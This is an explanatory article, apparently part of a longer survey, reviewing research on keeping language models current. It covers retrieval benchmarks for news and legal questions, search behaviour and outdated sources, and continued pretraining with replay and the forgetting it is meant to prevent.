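One question in the *StreamingQA* dataset (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), dated 30 May 2020, is what Donald Trump calls his plan to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, appeared in an article published on 19 May, so a model whose training text ends in 2019 could not have learned it.

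A retrieval system prepares for such questions by cutting each new article into short passages and adding them to an index, which makes them quick to find. When someone asks a question, a program called a retriever compares it with the indexed passages. BM25, the retriever in the Daily Oracle experiments, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A dense retriever uses an encoder to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The system then puts the best matches into the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

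The model can copy an unfamiliar name such as "Operation Warp Speed" from its prompt, as the outdated DeepMind model did with "Skripals". Indexing an article also takes far less compute than training on it. But the model's parameters don't change, so the system has to find the passage again for the next person who asks.

### Fourteen years of dated news

StreamingQA tests how much retrieval helps a stale model, and whether newer parameters still help once the model can search. It uses about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020. Each test question has a date in 2020. A language model wrote 27,620 of the questions, and people wrote 8,758. About half are recent questions, based on an article from the month before the question's date. The rest are past questions, which can be about any article since 2007. One past question asks which soft drinks company sponsored the racing driver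 Mark Webber's team in 2010 (Red Bull).

Liška and colleagues trained three versions of a Transformer-XL with 448 million parameters. They trained the stale version on news up to the end of 2019 and the retrained version from scratch on news up to the end of 2020, for 200,000 steps each. The third version started as the stale one and trained for 10,000 more steps on each month of 2020. All three learned to answer questions from examples dated 2019 or earlier.

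For the open-book tests, the researchers connected each version to a dense retriever that supplied 20 passages. They also tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a system built on Google's T5 that reads 64 passages together. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on the machine-written questions, with all of 2020's articles in the index:

| System | Questions | Stale | Updated monthly | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
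| Closed-book | Recent | 18.2 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Transformer-XL with search | Recent | 33.9 | 33.8 | 36.9 |
| FiD with search | Recent | 56.2 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| FiD given the source article | Recent | 72.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Closed-book | Past | 15.8 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| Transformer-XL with search | Past | 30.2 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| FiD with search | Past | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.4 |

Search raised the stale model's score on recent questions by 15.7 points, while retraining raised it by 5.7. Search helps as soon as the index includes the new articles. The stale FiD system scored 34.1 when its index stopped one quarter before the question, and 56.5 when the index included articles from the question's own quarter. Over the same quarter, monthly training raised the closed-book model's score only from 20.9 to 22.7.

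### Why newer parameters still helped

With the same search index, the stale Transformer-XL scored 2.9 points lower than the retrained one on recent questions. Liška and colleagues suggest that newer parameters compensate for the retriever's mistakes. The retriever's top 20 passages included the right one for only 57% of the recent machine-written questions. When the right passage is missing, a model trained on news from 2020 has a better chance of answering correctly.

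Some of the FiD results support this. On recent questions written by people, the stale FiD trailed the retrained one by 1.7 points when it relied on search results, but only 0.2 when the prompt contained the source article. But on machine-written questions, the source article barely changed the gap (0.8 points against 0.7), so retrieval mistakes may not fully explain it.

Monthly updates can refresh the parameters, and the study reports that each one takes 95% fewer steps than full retraining. Twelve updates, however, took 120,000 steps, or 60% of the 200,000 that one retraining needs. The updates improved FiD but not the Transformer-XL with search. The updated FiD's small lead over the retrained version on recent questions is close to the margin of error.

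Newer parameters and a newer index help with different questions. In closed-book tests, F1 was about 10 points higher on questions with the most common names, such as one about when Google will hold its annual conference, than on those with the rarest. A model reads about Google thousands of times in training but hardly ever about John Momis, the subject of another question. Common names are harder for the retriever, because so many articles mention Google that the right one has many competitors. The retriever ranked the right passage first about 5 points less often for the most common names than for the rarest. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the open-book scores.

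### RealTime QA and FreshQA

StreamingQA stopped at 2020, and the next two question sets tried to keep up with the news. RealTime QA, published in 2023, takes its questions from weekly news quizzes on sites such as CNN. According to *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each week's batch has about 30 questions. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so one week's scores are weak evidence of which of two models is better.

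FreshQA, published in 2024, has about 600 human-written questions, some based on false assumptions. Its maintainers update the answers but not the questions, which makes it a weak test of search for newer models. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that, without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and GPT-5.2 scored 72.2%. Both got about 47% on the 154 fast-changing questions.

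Search still helps on harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined fast-changing questions from FreshQA and two harder sets. On the FreshQA part, search raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.4% to 85.7%. On all three sets together, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 144 questions in total, but these gains are too large to be due to chance.

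### Questions about this week's news

OKBench makes a new test every day. GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions from articles published in the past 24 hours and checks them for clarity. The set for 22 March 2025 has 2,350 questions and cost $4.21 to produce. Li and colleagues gave models the question alone, the question with its source article, or the question with passages from a retriever.

Without any articles, GPT-4o answered 60.0% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.9%. With the source news article, they reached 96.6% and 94.8%, which nearly closed the gap between them. Every model tested scored at least 90% with the article, except those with about a billion parameters or fewer, which scored 55 to 59%.

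GPT-4o's 60% accuracy without articles is high for events it couldn't have read about. Many of the questions weren't about new events. For example, one asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. When people checked 200 questions, 92% were clear, but only 66% were both clear and dependent on that day's news. OKBench therefore probably understates how much search helps.

The test also makes searching look easier than it is. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.5% when given the three best passages that BM25 found among one day's articles, and 91.2% when BM25 searched ten days' articles. With a dense retriever, it scored 77.7% and 68.6%. The questions come from the articles and share many words with them, which suits BM25. Each index also contains the source article and at most ten days of other news, whereas a live search engine has to find the right page among years of older ones.

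LiveNewsBench is closer to a live search. Its main test has 200 questions about events of November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote each question from several articles on one event, so that a model would need more than one source, and a person approved every question. The models could make up to five searches and open five pages. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | No search | With search |
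|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 27.0 |

Models that scored about equally low without search scored very differently with it. Some of the difference comes from basic errors in using the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking formatted its search or browsing requests incorrectly in 44% of samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service instead of the researchers' setup, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not see how those services work or limit how often they search, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

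They also report that a larger search budget improves every model. Every model did score higher with seven searches than with one, but scores did not rise at every step. Between five and seven searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 67.0% and GPT-4.1 from 72.5% to 66.5%. Drops this large suggest that results vary a lot from run to run, or that extra searches can hurt.

### Changed laws

News questions usually need the latest information, but legal questions need the law in force on the relevant date, which may be newer than the model's training text or long out of date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested both cases with 312 questions on German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 candidate questions from successive versions of the law, and legal experts kept fewer than half.

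In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. Email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but the objection previously needed a handwritten signature, so a model that knows only the old rule will wrongly side with the landlord. Another question requires a rule that has since changed. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood test on a driver who seems drunk, although a judge is available to decide. The order was unlawful because the amendment allowing such orders was not made until that August.

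The researchers compared models with no documents, models with web search, and models connected to a database of statutes. The database system finds the date in the question, removes every version of the law that wasn't in force then, and retrieves passages from the rest. The table shows the percentage of legal conclusions that were fully correct. It leaves out a third group of questions, 84 that involve several provisions, and a second way of choosing passages from the database that worked about as well.

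| Model | Law needed | No documents | Web search | Database filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | New | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Old | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. GPT-5.1 scored 40% without documents, as we'd expect from a model that confidently applies the old rule. None of its answers without documents had fully correct legal reasoning, and only 3.5% did with web search. The scores without documents may be somewhat too low, though, because the prompt told models to rely on the legal texts provided and to refuse if they were insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions on new law.

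Web search helped the two Claude models a lot and the others little or not at all. On questions that needed old law, models with web search did much better on cases dated after October 2014 than on older ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a statute. The database had no such bias, but it had advantages that a lawyer's own search tool may lack, because the questions came from the statutes it contained and each included a date for the program to find. Turning off the date filter for a subset of questions reduced accuracy substantially.

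### Whether to search at all

A model with a search tool usually decides when to use it. Sahil Kale found in *Look It Up* (2026) that four models searched on 87.5 to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. Models can search far less often when nothing in the task looks like a question about current events, as with the coding problems on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched.

To decide well, a model has to judge how quickly an answer goes out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tested this by asking six open models to give each of 4,031 questions one of twelve labels, from "within an hour" to "never", without answering it. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, matched the reference label 52% of the time and was within one step of it 79% of the time. Another language model had assigned the reference labels, and people agreed with them only 76% of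 the time, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of good judgment.

How quickly an answer goes out of date can depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 such questions twice, each time with a different description of the situation. It was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right with both only 15% of the time. If its answers in the two cases were unrelated, it would have been right with both about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model often gave the same label regardless of the situation. The test did not include actual searches or the leading commercial models.

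### Old pages and unopened ones

A search can also return an outdated page, because old articles stay online and a question about who runs a company matches a page from last year as well as one from last week. In StreamingQA, the median gap between the right article and the retrieved one fell from 1,101 days to 41 when the retriever was given the dates of both the question and the articles.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied what models do with search results. They collected 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company finances and drug labels. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's website once, received 18 results and opened none of them, then replied that Chriss was the CEO, citing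 an outdated article on that site.

Such errors were uncommon on direct questions. Of those it answered, Luna got 93.5% right with live search and 23.3% without it. But in 53.6% of its searches, it answered from the snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each link, without opening a page.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same saved search results. Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports questions, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Models that read less may also be worse in other ways, so these gaps don't prove that opening pages prevents errors.

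In a smaller experiment, Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about a player's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the Wikipedia page itself. It opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the same page was already in the prompt, it made no such mistakes. Most prompts in the study required a final line in a fixed format. This requirement made Luna less likely to endorse false claims, so these errors are probably more common in ordinary conversations.

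### When the right page is in the prompt

A model can give the old answer even with the right page in its prompt. In the experiment on players' clubs, Qwen3-8B endorsed 16 of 49 outdated claims without the Wikipedia page and 8 with it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Marjanovic and colleagues that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact changes was a better predictor of this than how well known it is. This makes retrieval less effective for changing facts, which are the ones for which an out-of-date model most needs new documents.

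Walters and colleagues examined the internal workings of three open models to see how they arrive at the old answer. One prompt lists facts about the footballer Anthony Gordon, including that he plays for Newcastle United, and then gives his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which club each layer favoured. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club led in the earlier of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same reversal. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club led throughout. These estimates describe the failure but don't show its cause. Because the prompt itself states the old club, we also can't tell how much the model's training contributes to the error.

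Conflicting pages seem to cause more trouble for larger models. Hu and colleagues reran each question that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed, first giving the model only the documents that contain the answer. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results back. If it then failed again, those results must have distracted it. Distraction was the main cause of failure for both models, ahead of not finding the answer. The two models failed only 94 times in total, and the researchers attributed some of those failures to outdated answer keys.

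Choosing the newest page doesn't always resolve a conflict between search results. For example, on the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an old page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied on four. A page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as having the most, but it counts only performing artists. A model that relied on the newer page would answer a narrower question than the one asked.

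### Facts that keep changing

During a long task, a model may collect several versions of the same fact in its prompt, such as successive vote counts on election night. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, built a test called OAKS for this situation. A model reads a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each piece. The answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average. The test has two sets of texts, one of synthetic stories and one of 39 novels.

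The 14 models tested averaged 39.4% on the stories and 57.5% on the novels. The highest scores were 66.3% on the stories (Gemini 3 Pro) and 76.7% on the novels (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Scores were lower for questions whose answers changed most often. Replacing the full text with the 30 pieces most relevant to the question made little difference on average, but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the stories to 51.3%. A retriever that matches by topic isn't designed to pick the latest of many similar pieces.

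Models both missed real changes and reported changes that had not happened. Kim and colleagues tested six versions of four models on the stories. When the right answer changed, the models switched to it 38% of the time and stayed with a wrong answer 21% of the time. When the right answer stayed the same, they switched to a wrong one 32% of the time. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to change their answers too rarely, and GPT-OSS and Qwen3 too often.

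Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the stories from 43.2% to 56.2%. The model missed far fewer changes altogether, but it slightly more often lost track of answers it had already got right.

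## Can further training keep a model up to date?

Search doesn't change a model's parameters. A developer can instead continue pretraining the model on newer text, which costs much less than starting from scratch. The risk is forgetting, because a change to the parameters that improves predictions of this year's text can worsen predictions of older text or make the model lose facts it had learned. The results of the two largest experiments discussed here, from 2025 and 2026, seem to conflict on how serious this is.

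### Training on each article after predicting it

In their 2021 study, Lazaridou and colleagues updated the stale model with a method called dynamic evaluation. The model predicted the test articles from 2018 and 2019 in date order, and after each article the researchers took a few training steps on it. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on that article, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Because the model predicts every article before training on it, its score doesn't benefit from having seen the text.

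On WMT news, perplexity changed as follows:

| Words | Stale model | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 | 22.17 |
| Emerging new words | 109.7 | 66.3 |
| Emerging new words, first mention in an article | 695 | 357 |

Perplexity on emerging words, such as "Novichok", fell by 40%, but overall perplexity fell by just over 1%, closing about a fifth of the gap with the control, whose perplexity was 21.11. Emerging words are too rare for even a large improvement on them to change the average much. The model also had little new text to learn from. The 24,000 test articles contain about 13 million words, perhaps a twentieth of the control's training text from the same two years.

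Dynamic evaluation worked much better on arXiv abstracts, where perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38. On WMT, updating only the bias terms, 198,000 of the model's 287 million parameters, gave the same benefit. That is too few parameters to store much detail about individual events, so much of the gain probably came from a general adjustment to the news topics of the time.

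The updated model did worse than the original on text from before 2018, and the gap was larger for older text. Lazaridou and colleagues drew that pre-2018 text from the model's original training data, so part of the gap may come from forgetting memorised articles. In StreamingQA, monthly updates similarly raised closed-book scores on recent questions and slightly lowered them on past ones.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

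*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), from Apple and the University of Washington, tested repeated updating on a much larger scale. The researchers used 114 Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024 and treated each as newly released. They pretrained a model of 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first dump, then updated it on the other 113 in order. Including pretraining, one version used 220 billion tokens and another 440 billion, so each update used about 1 billion or 2.9 billion tokens. They also trained models of 1 billion parameters using the 220-billion-token total.

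To keep later information out of the data for earlier months, the developers skipped a quality filter that others use, because it had been trained on pages from all years. They removed near-duplicates within each month but not between months, since a page that reappears in a later month may have a few changed facts.

Li and colleagues tested 12 versions of each model, saved about a year apart, on web text from across the whole period. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training month and a column for each test month. Each score is the version's loss minus the loss of a reference model on the same test. They trained the reference model, which is the same size, from scratch on 220 billion tokens from all months up to July 2024. A score of 0.05 therefore means a perplexity about 5% higher than that of a model trained on the whole period at once.

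Suppose, with invented numbers, that the matrix for three versions is:

| | Tested on 2014 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated to 2014 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Updated to 2019 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Updated to 2024 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The backward score is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the test text is older than the newest training text. A high value is a sign that the model has forgotten older text, and here it is 0.07. The same-month score is the average of the diagonal. It measures how well the model learns new text, and here it is 0.02. The forward score is the average of the cells above the diagonal, where the model is out of date because the test text is newer than its training text. Here it is 0.17.

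### Learning rates, penalties and replay

Developers normally lower the learning rate along a curve that ends near zero at the last training step. When a new dump arrives every month, training has no last step, so the simplest approach is to restart the curve each month. The best starting value was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the original pretraining value. Higher values made every score worse, and lower ones reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new text. A variant also lowers the starting value from month to month, as if all eleven years followed one long curve.

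Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. One method penalises the model for making different predictions from last month's version, but made practically no difference. Another penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for older text, which reduced forgetting somewhat, but the model learned less from the new text. Both methods took about 30% more computing time.

To replay older data, Li and colleagues tried giving half of the tokens in each monthly update to the new dump and splitting the other half evenly among all earlier dumps. They also tried giving every month so far an equal share, which means that less than 1% of the text in the last update is new.

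These are the scores on general web text for the models with 3 billion parameters. "Falling rates" means that the starting learning rate declined from month to month:

| Method | Total tokens | Backward | Same month | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling rates | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
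| Replay, equal shares | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, falling rates | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrained about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The model trained only on new text did best on the current month's text, but its perplexity on older text was about 8.5% above the reference. Replaying old text as half of the training data removed nearly all of that increase but made the model slightly worse on the current month's text. The smaller models forgot more, but the methods ranked in much the same order.

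Whatever the method, perplexity on text from later months was 16 to 18% higher than the reference. Updating a model makes it current, but it then goes out of date about as badly as before.

### The cost of updating and of retraining

The last row of the table is for seven models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, one about every two years, using 1.16 trillion tokens in all. Each test used the latest model available at the time. The model with half replay and falling learning rates matched this series on older text and beat it on current and future text, using 38% as many tokens.

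Much of the updated model's lead on current text comes from the timing of the retraining. A model retrained every two years can be almost two years out of date when a new dump arrives, while the updated model has just trained on that dump. Retraining from scratch every month would have removed this difference in timing, but by a rough calculation it would have taken about 19 trillion tokens.

A developer who needs only the final model saves nothing by updating an older one. The last retrained model was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens as well, its scores were 0.025 backward, 0.055 for the same month and 0.171 forward, all worse than those of the retrained series. For the same number of training tokens, training from scratch on text from all years still gives the better model.

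A small gap also remained on general skills. The last retrained model averaged 50.6% on 22 standard tasks, while the model with half replay and falling learning rates averaged 49.3%. Part of this gap may be because the updated models all started from 110 billion tokens of 2013 text. A model with the same start that then trained on the other 113 months mixed together scored only 49.9%.

The updates needed modest computing by current standards. The 113 in the larger version took about 4,500 GPU-hours on H100s, or roughly three days on the 64 GPUs the researchers used. They did not count the cost of storing old text for replay, and a developer may have to delete some of that text.

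### Subjects where replay hurts

The best amount of replay depends on the subject. These are same-month scores on more specialised tests, for models with 440 billion tokens and for the retrained series:

| Test text | New text only | Half replay | Half replay, falling rates | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
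| Names in changed Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

PyTorch came out in 2016, so earlier dumps contain nothing about it, and replaying them uses up tokens that could have gone to newer pages. The method that did best overall on web text was therefore the worst of the four on PyTorch. NumPy dates from 1995 and is most prominent in the early dumps, and no updated model matched the retrained series on it. Mathematics changes slowly, and text from before 2016 was the most useful for it.

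In the Wikipedia results, a model's score on passages from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's dump, even without replay. The model seems to keep learning about earlier events from later pages, which fits with models knowing less about events close to their cutoff.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Li and colleagues also built questions from Wikipedia, but their models answered so few correctly that the trends were mostly noise. So we know that updating a small model makes it better at predicting new text, but we don't know whether the updated model can answer questions about new facts.

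### Updating six finished models

In September 2026, Öncel and colleagues tested whether further training could keep models up to date. They took the six open models they had first tested on Daily Oracle, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each one further on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled after its cutoff. The crawls ran from March 2024 to June 2025 for most of the models, and began in mid-August 2024 for Gemma 3. The main runs used the 6 billion tokens rated highest for educational value, and others used a broader selection of 40 billion tokens. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls had not appeared in an earlier one, so much of the text may not have been new to the models.

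The researchers then ran the models on Daily Oracle questions from January 2020 to June 2025. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer and runs from 0 to 1. They also wrote a new set of questions from pages published after their last training dump. The gains were:

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Events after all the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
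| OLMo 2 7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Average | +0.027 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

The average gains on events before and after the cutoff are both statistically significant. Öncel and colleagues conclude that models can absorb new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier knowledge. They suggest that models whose original pretraining used fewer tokens per parameter gain more, but the correlation across six models is not significant and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern.

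They chose the best learning rate for each model but don't describe a separate set of questions used to choose it. If they used the test questions, the gains are somewhat too high, since the best of several noisy results is partly luck. When they repeated the training of two models, scores on events after the cutoff moved by 0.012 and 0.015. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because three Qwen3 models gained between 0.028 and 0.054 without any search over learning rates.

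### Did the models learn the news?

The last column of the table covers events that no model could have read about, yet the average gain there was about two thirds as large as on events that the training text did cover. The gain on events before the cutoff was about the same size as in the last column. If some common cause added about 0.028 everywhere, only about 0.015 of the gain on covered events is left for recall of new facts, which is no more than the difference between two runs of the same training. This estimate is rough because the three question sets may differ in difficulty.

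Another of their experiments points the same way. They split the new text into three half-years and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in turn, testing it after each round (macro-F1):

| Questions about | Original model | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
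| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

Öncel and colleagues ran this test to see whether forgetting builds up over repeated updates, and found that it didn't. The score on 2020 to 2023 ended where it began, and the final model did about as well as one trained on all the text at once. The bottom row also shows that text from early 2024 raised the score on events of early 2025 by 0.059, more than it did for any other period. Text from early 2025 then added only 0.013.

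The amount of training text had little effect on scores. Going from 6 billion tokens to 40 billion made no difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 8B and raised OLMo 2 1B's score by 0.02. In the two models tracked during training, scores stopped rising after the first third. A model that was learning individual news facts should have gained from more text, although the extra pages were of lower quality.

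Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from articles that were in the training text. Gains on these were about the same as on Daily Oracle, where only about 1% of the questions came from such articles. They take this as evidence against memorisation, but it is equally evidence that the models retained little of what those articles reported.

Newer background knowledge could explain part of the gain. Zhang and Stadie found that news-style text helped a model forecast events even when the text left out the outcomes. The models may also have become better at the test's format. On true/false questions about events after its cutoff, Gemma 3's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Macro-F1 penalises a model that leans heavily towards one answer, so much of the rise in macro-F1 probably came from a more even mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

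Training the same models on 6 billion tokens of equally good text from before the cutoff would help to decide between these explanations, but Öncel and colleagues report no such test. If those models gained as much, the date of the text would not explain the gains.

### Answers that changed

Average scores can hide losses, so the researchers counted the questions on which each model switched between a right and a wrong answer. On true/false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across 191 results from different models and settings, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 more answers lost. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

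Some of these losses are changed guesses rather than forgotten facts. Suppose a model guesses on 60% of the true/false questions, and after further training it guesses again at random on the same questions. About 15% of all answers will then change from wrong to right and another 15% from right to wrong, though the model has lost no knowledge. Answers switched less often on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is less likely. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.2% and lost 2.1% on those questions.

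The counts are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. For OLMo 2 7B on older true/false questions, the switches imply a rise of 16.7 percentage points, but the reported accuracy rises from 62% to 69%.

### General skills and learning rates

On thirteen standard tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, each model's average score stayed within 0.01 of the original, but scores on some individual tests changed much more. After training on the smaller selection, OLMo 2 1B's score fell from 57% to 50% on questions that need common sense and rose from 62% to 72% on yes/no questions about a passage.

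Öncel and colleagues also report that current knowledge and general ability were best at different learning rates. For Gemma 3, scores on Daily Oracle were highest at a rate of 0.00003 and collapsed at 0.0003, while the average on the thirteen tests kept rising, from 0.46 originally to 0.52 at the highest rate. They conclude that developers must choose between current facts and general ability.

The evidence for that conflict is weak. Three of the thirteen tests account for the whole rise: SciQ (43% to 86%), BoolQ (38% to 62%) and ARC-Easy (46% to 64%). The two other models of about the same size scored over 90% on SciQ before any further training, and Gemma's initial 38% on BoolQ is well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. The original model was probably mishandling the format of these tests, and the high learning rate may only have changed how it handled that format.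 Gemma's score on basic arithmetic fell from 55% to 47%.

The recommended learning rate of 0.00003 doesn't suit every model either. OLMo 2 1B improved on Daily Oracle when trained at a rate of 0.000001, but at about 0.000026 it ended slightly below its starting score.

### Smaller updates and later fine-tuning

A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves these tables unchanged and learns a correction to each one, stored as the product of two much thinner tables. A rank-128 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 table needs 256,000 numbers instead of a million. On events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before further training, 0.540 after ordinary continued pretraining and 0.534 after LoRA with rank-256 corrections. Both methods took about as long to train, but LoRA needed less memory, and a developer can undo its update by removing the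 corrections.

Before release, developers fine-tune a base model on example answers and often on pairs of better and worse answers. Öncel and colleagues gave updated and original models the same fine-tuning to see whether the gains from updating remain afterward. With example answers only, the updated OLMo 2 7B averaged 53% on Daily Oracle and the original 48%. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker. Its updated versions were 1 to 3 points more accurate on average, but their macro-F1 on true/false questions about events after the cutoff was lower than the original's (0.43 to 0.51, against 0.52).

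### Why one study found forgetting and the other hardly any

Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to pages that recur across web crawls. A dump from 2025 contains many pages that were already online in 2022, so training on it automatically replays old text. But recurring pages can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also kept the pages that recur from month to month, and their models forgot a great deal unless the researchers added replay.

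Pages that recur from month to month probably help. When Li and colleagues removed pages that had already appeared in recent months, their replay models got better at Wikipedia names but much worse at NumPy documentation, where the same-month score worsened from 0.038 to 0.088. Li and colleagues suspect the removal left too few pages on rare subjects. Öncel and colleagues didn't test what happens without the recurring pages.

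The most obvious difference is the time span. Li and colleagues made 113 updates over eleven years, while Öncel and colleagues covered at most sixteen months. In the *TiC-LM* experiment without replay, the backward score was only 0.002 over the first ten months, which the researchers used for tuning, and 0.072 over the whole period at the same learning rate. Had they stopped after ten months, they would have seen almost no forgetting either.

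The starting models also differ. The 3-billion-parameter model in *TiC-LM* was trained on 110 billion tokens from a single dump and then, in the larger version, on three times as much new text. The models that Öncel and colleagues updated had already been trained on between 2 and 15 trillion tokens. The new text added at most 0.3% to that in the main runs and at most about 2% in the runs on 40 billion tokens. Öncel and colleagues also used much lower learning rates, and in their results forgetting increased with the learning rate. Training on a small amount of new text in small steps is less likely to overwrite what a model has already learned.

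Finally, the two studies measured different things. Loss on web text rises when a model gets worse at predicting the wording, layout or subject matter of old pages. Daily Oracle only has questions about news from 2020 onwards, and several of the models scored so close to chance that they had little accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues also compared an updated model with one trained on all the years at once, while Öncel and colleagues compared it with its own earlier version. A model can do better than its earlier version and still do worse on older material than a retrained one.

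So the two results are compatible. A small update does little harm to a well-trained model, at least over a year or so, but a developer who keeps updating the same model for many years needs replay.

### Does the order of the original training matter?

Some models may be easier to update than others because of how they were first trained. Kyutai researchers had found that training a model on web snapshots in date order favours recent facts over old ones. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested whether this order also makes new facts easier to add.

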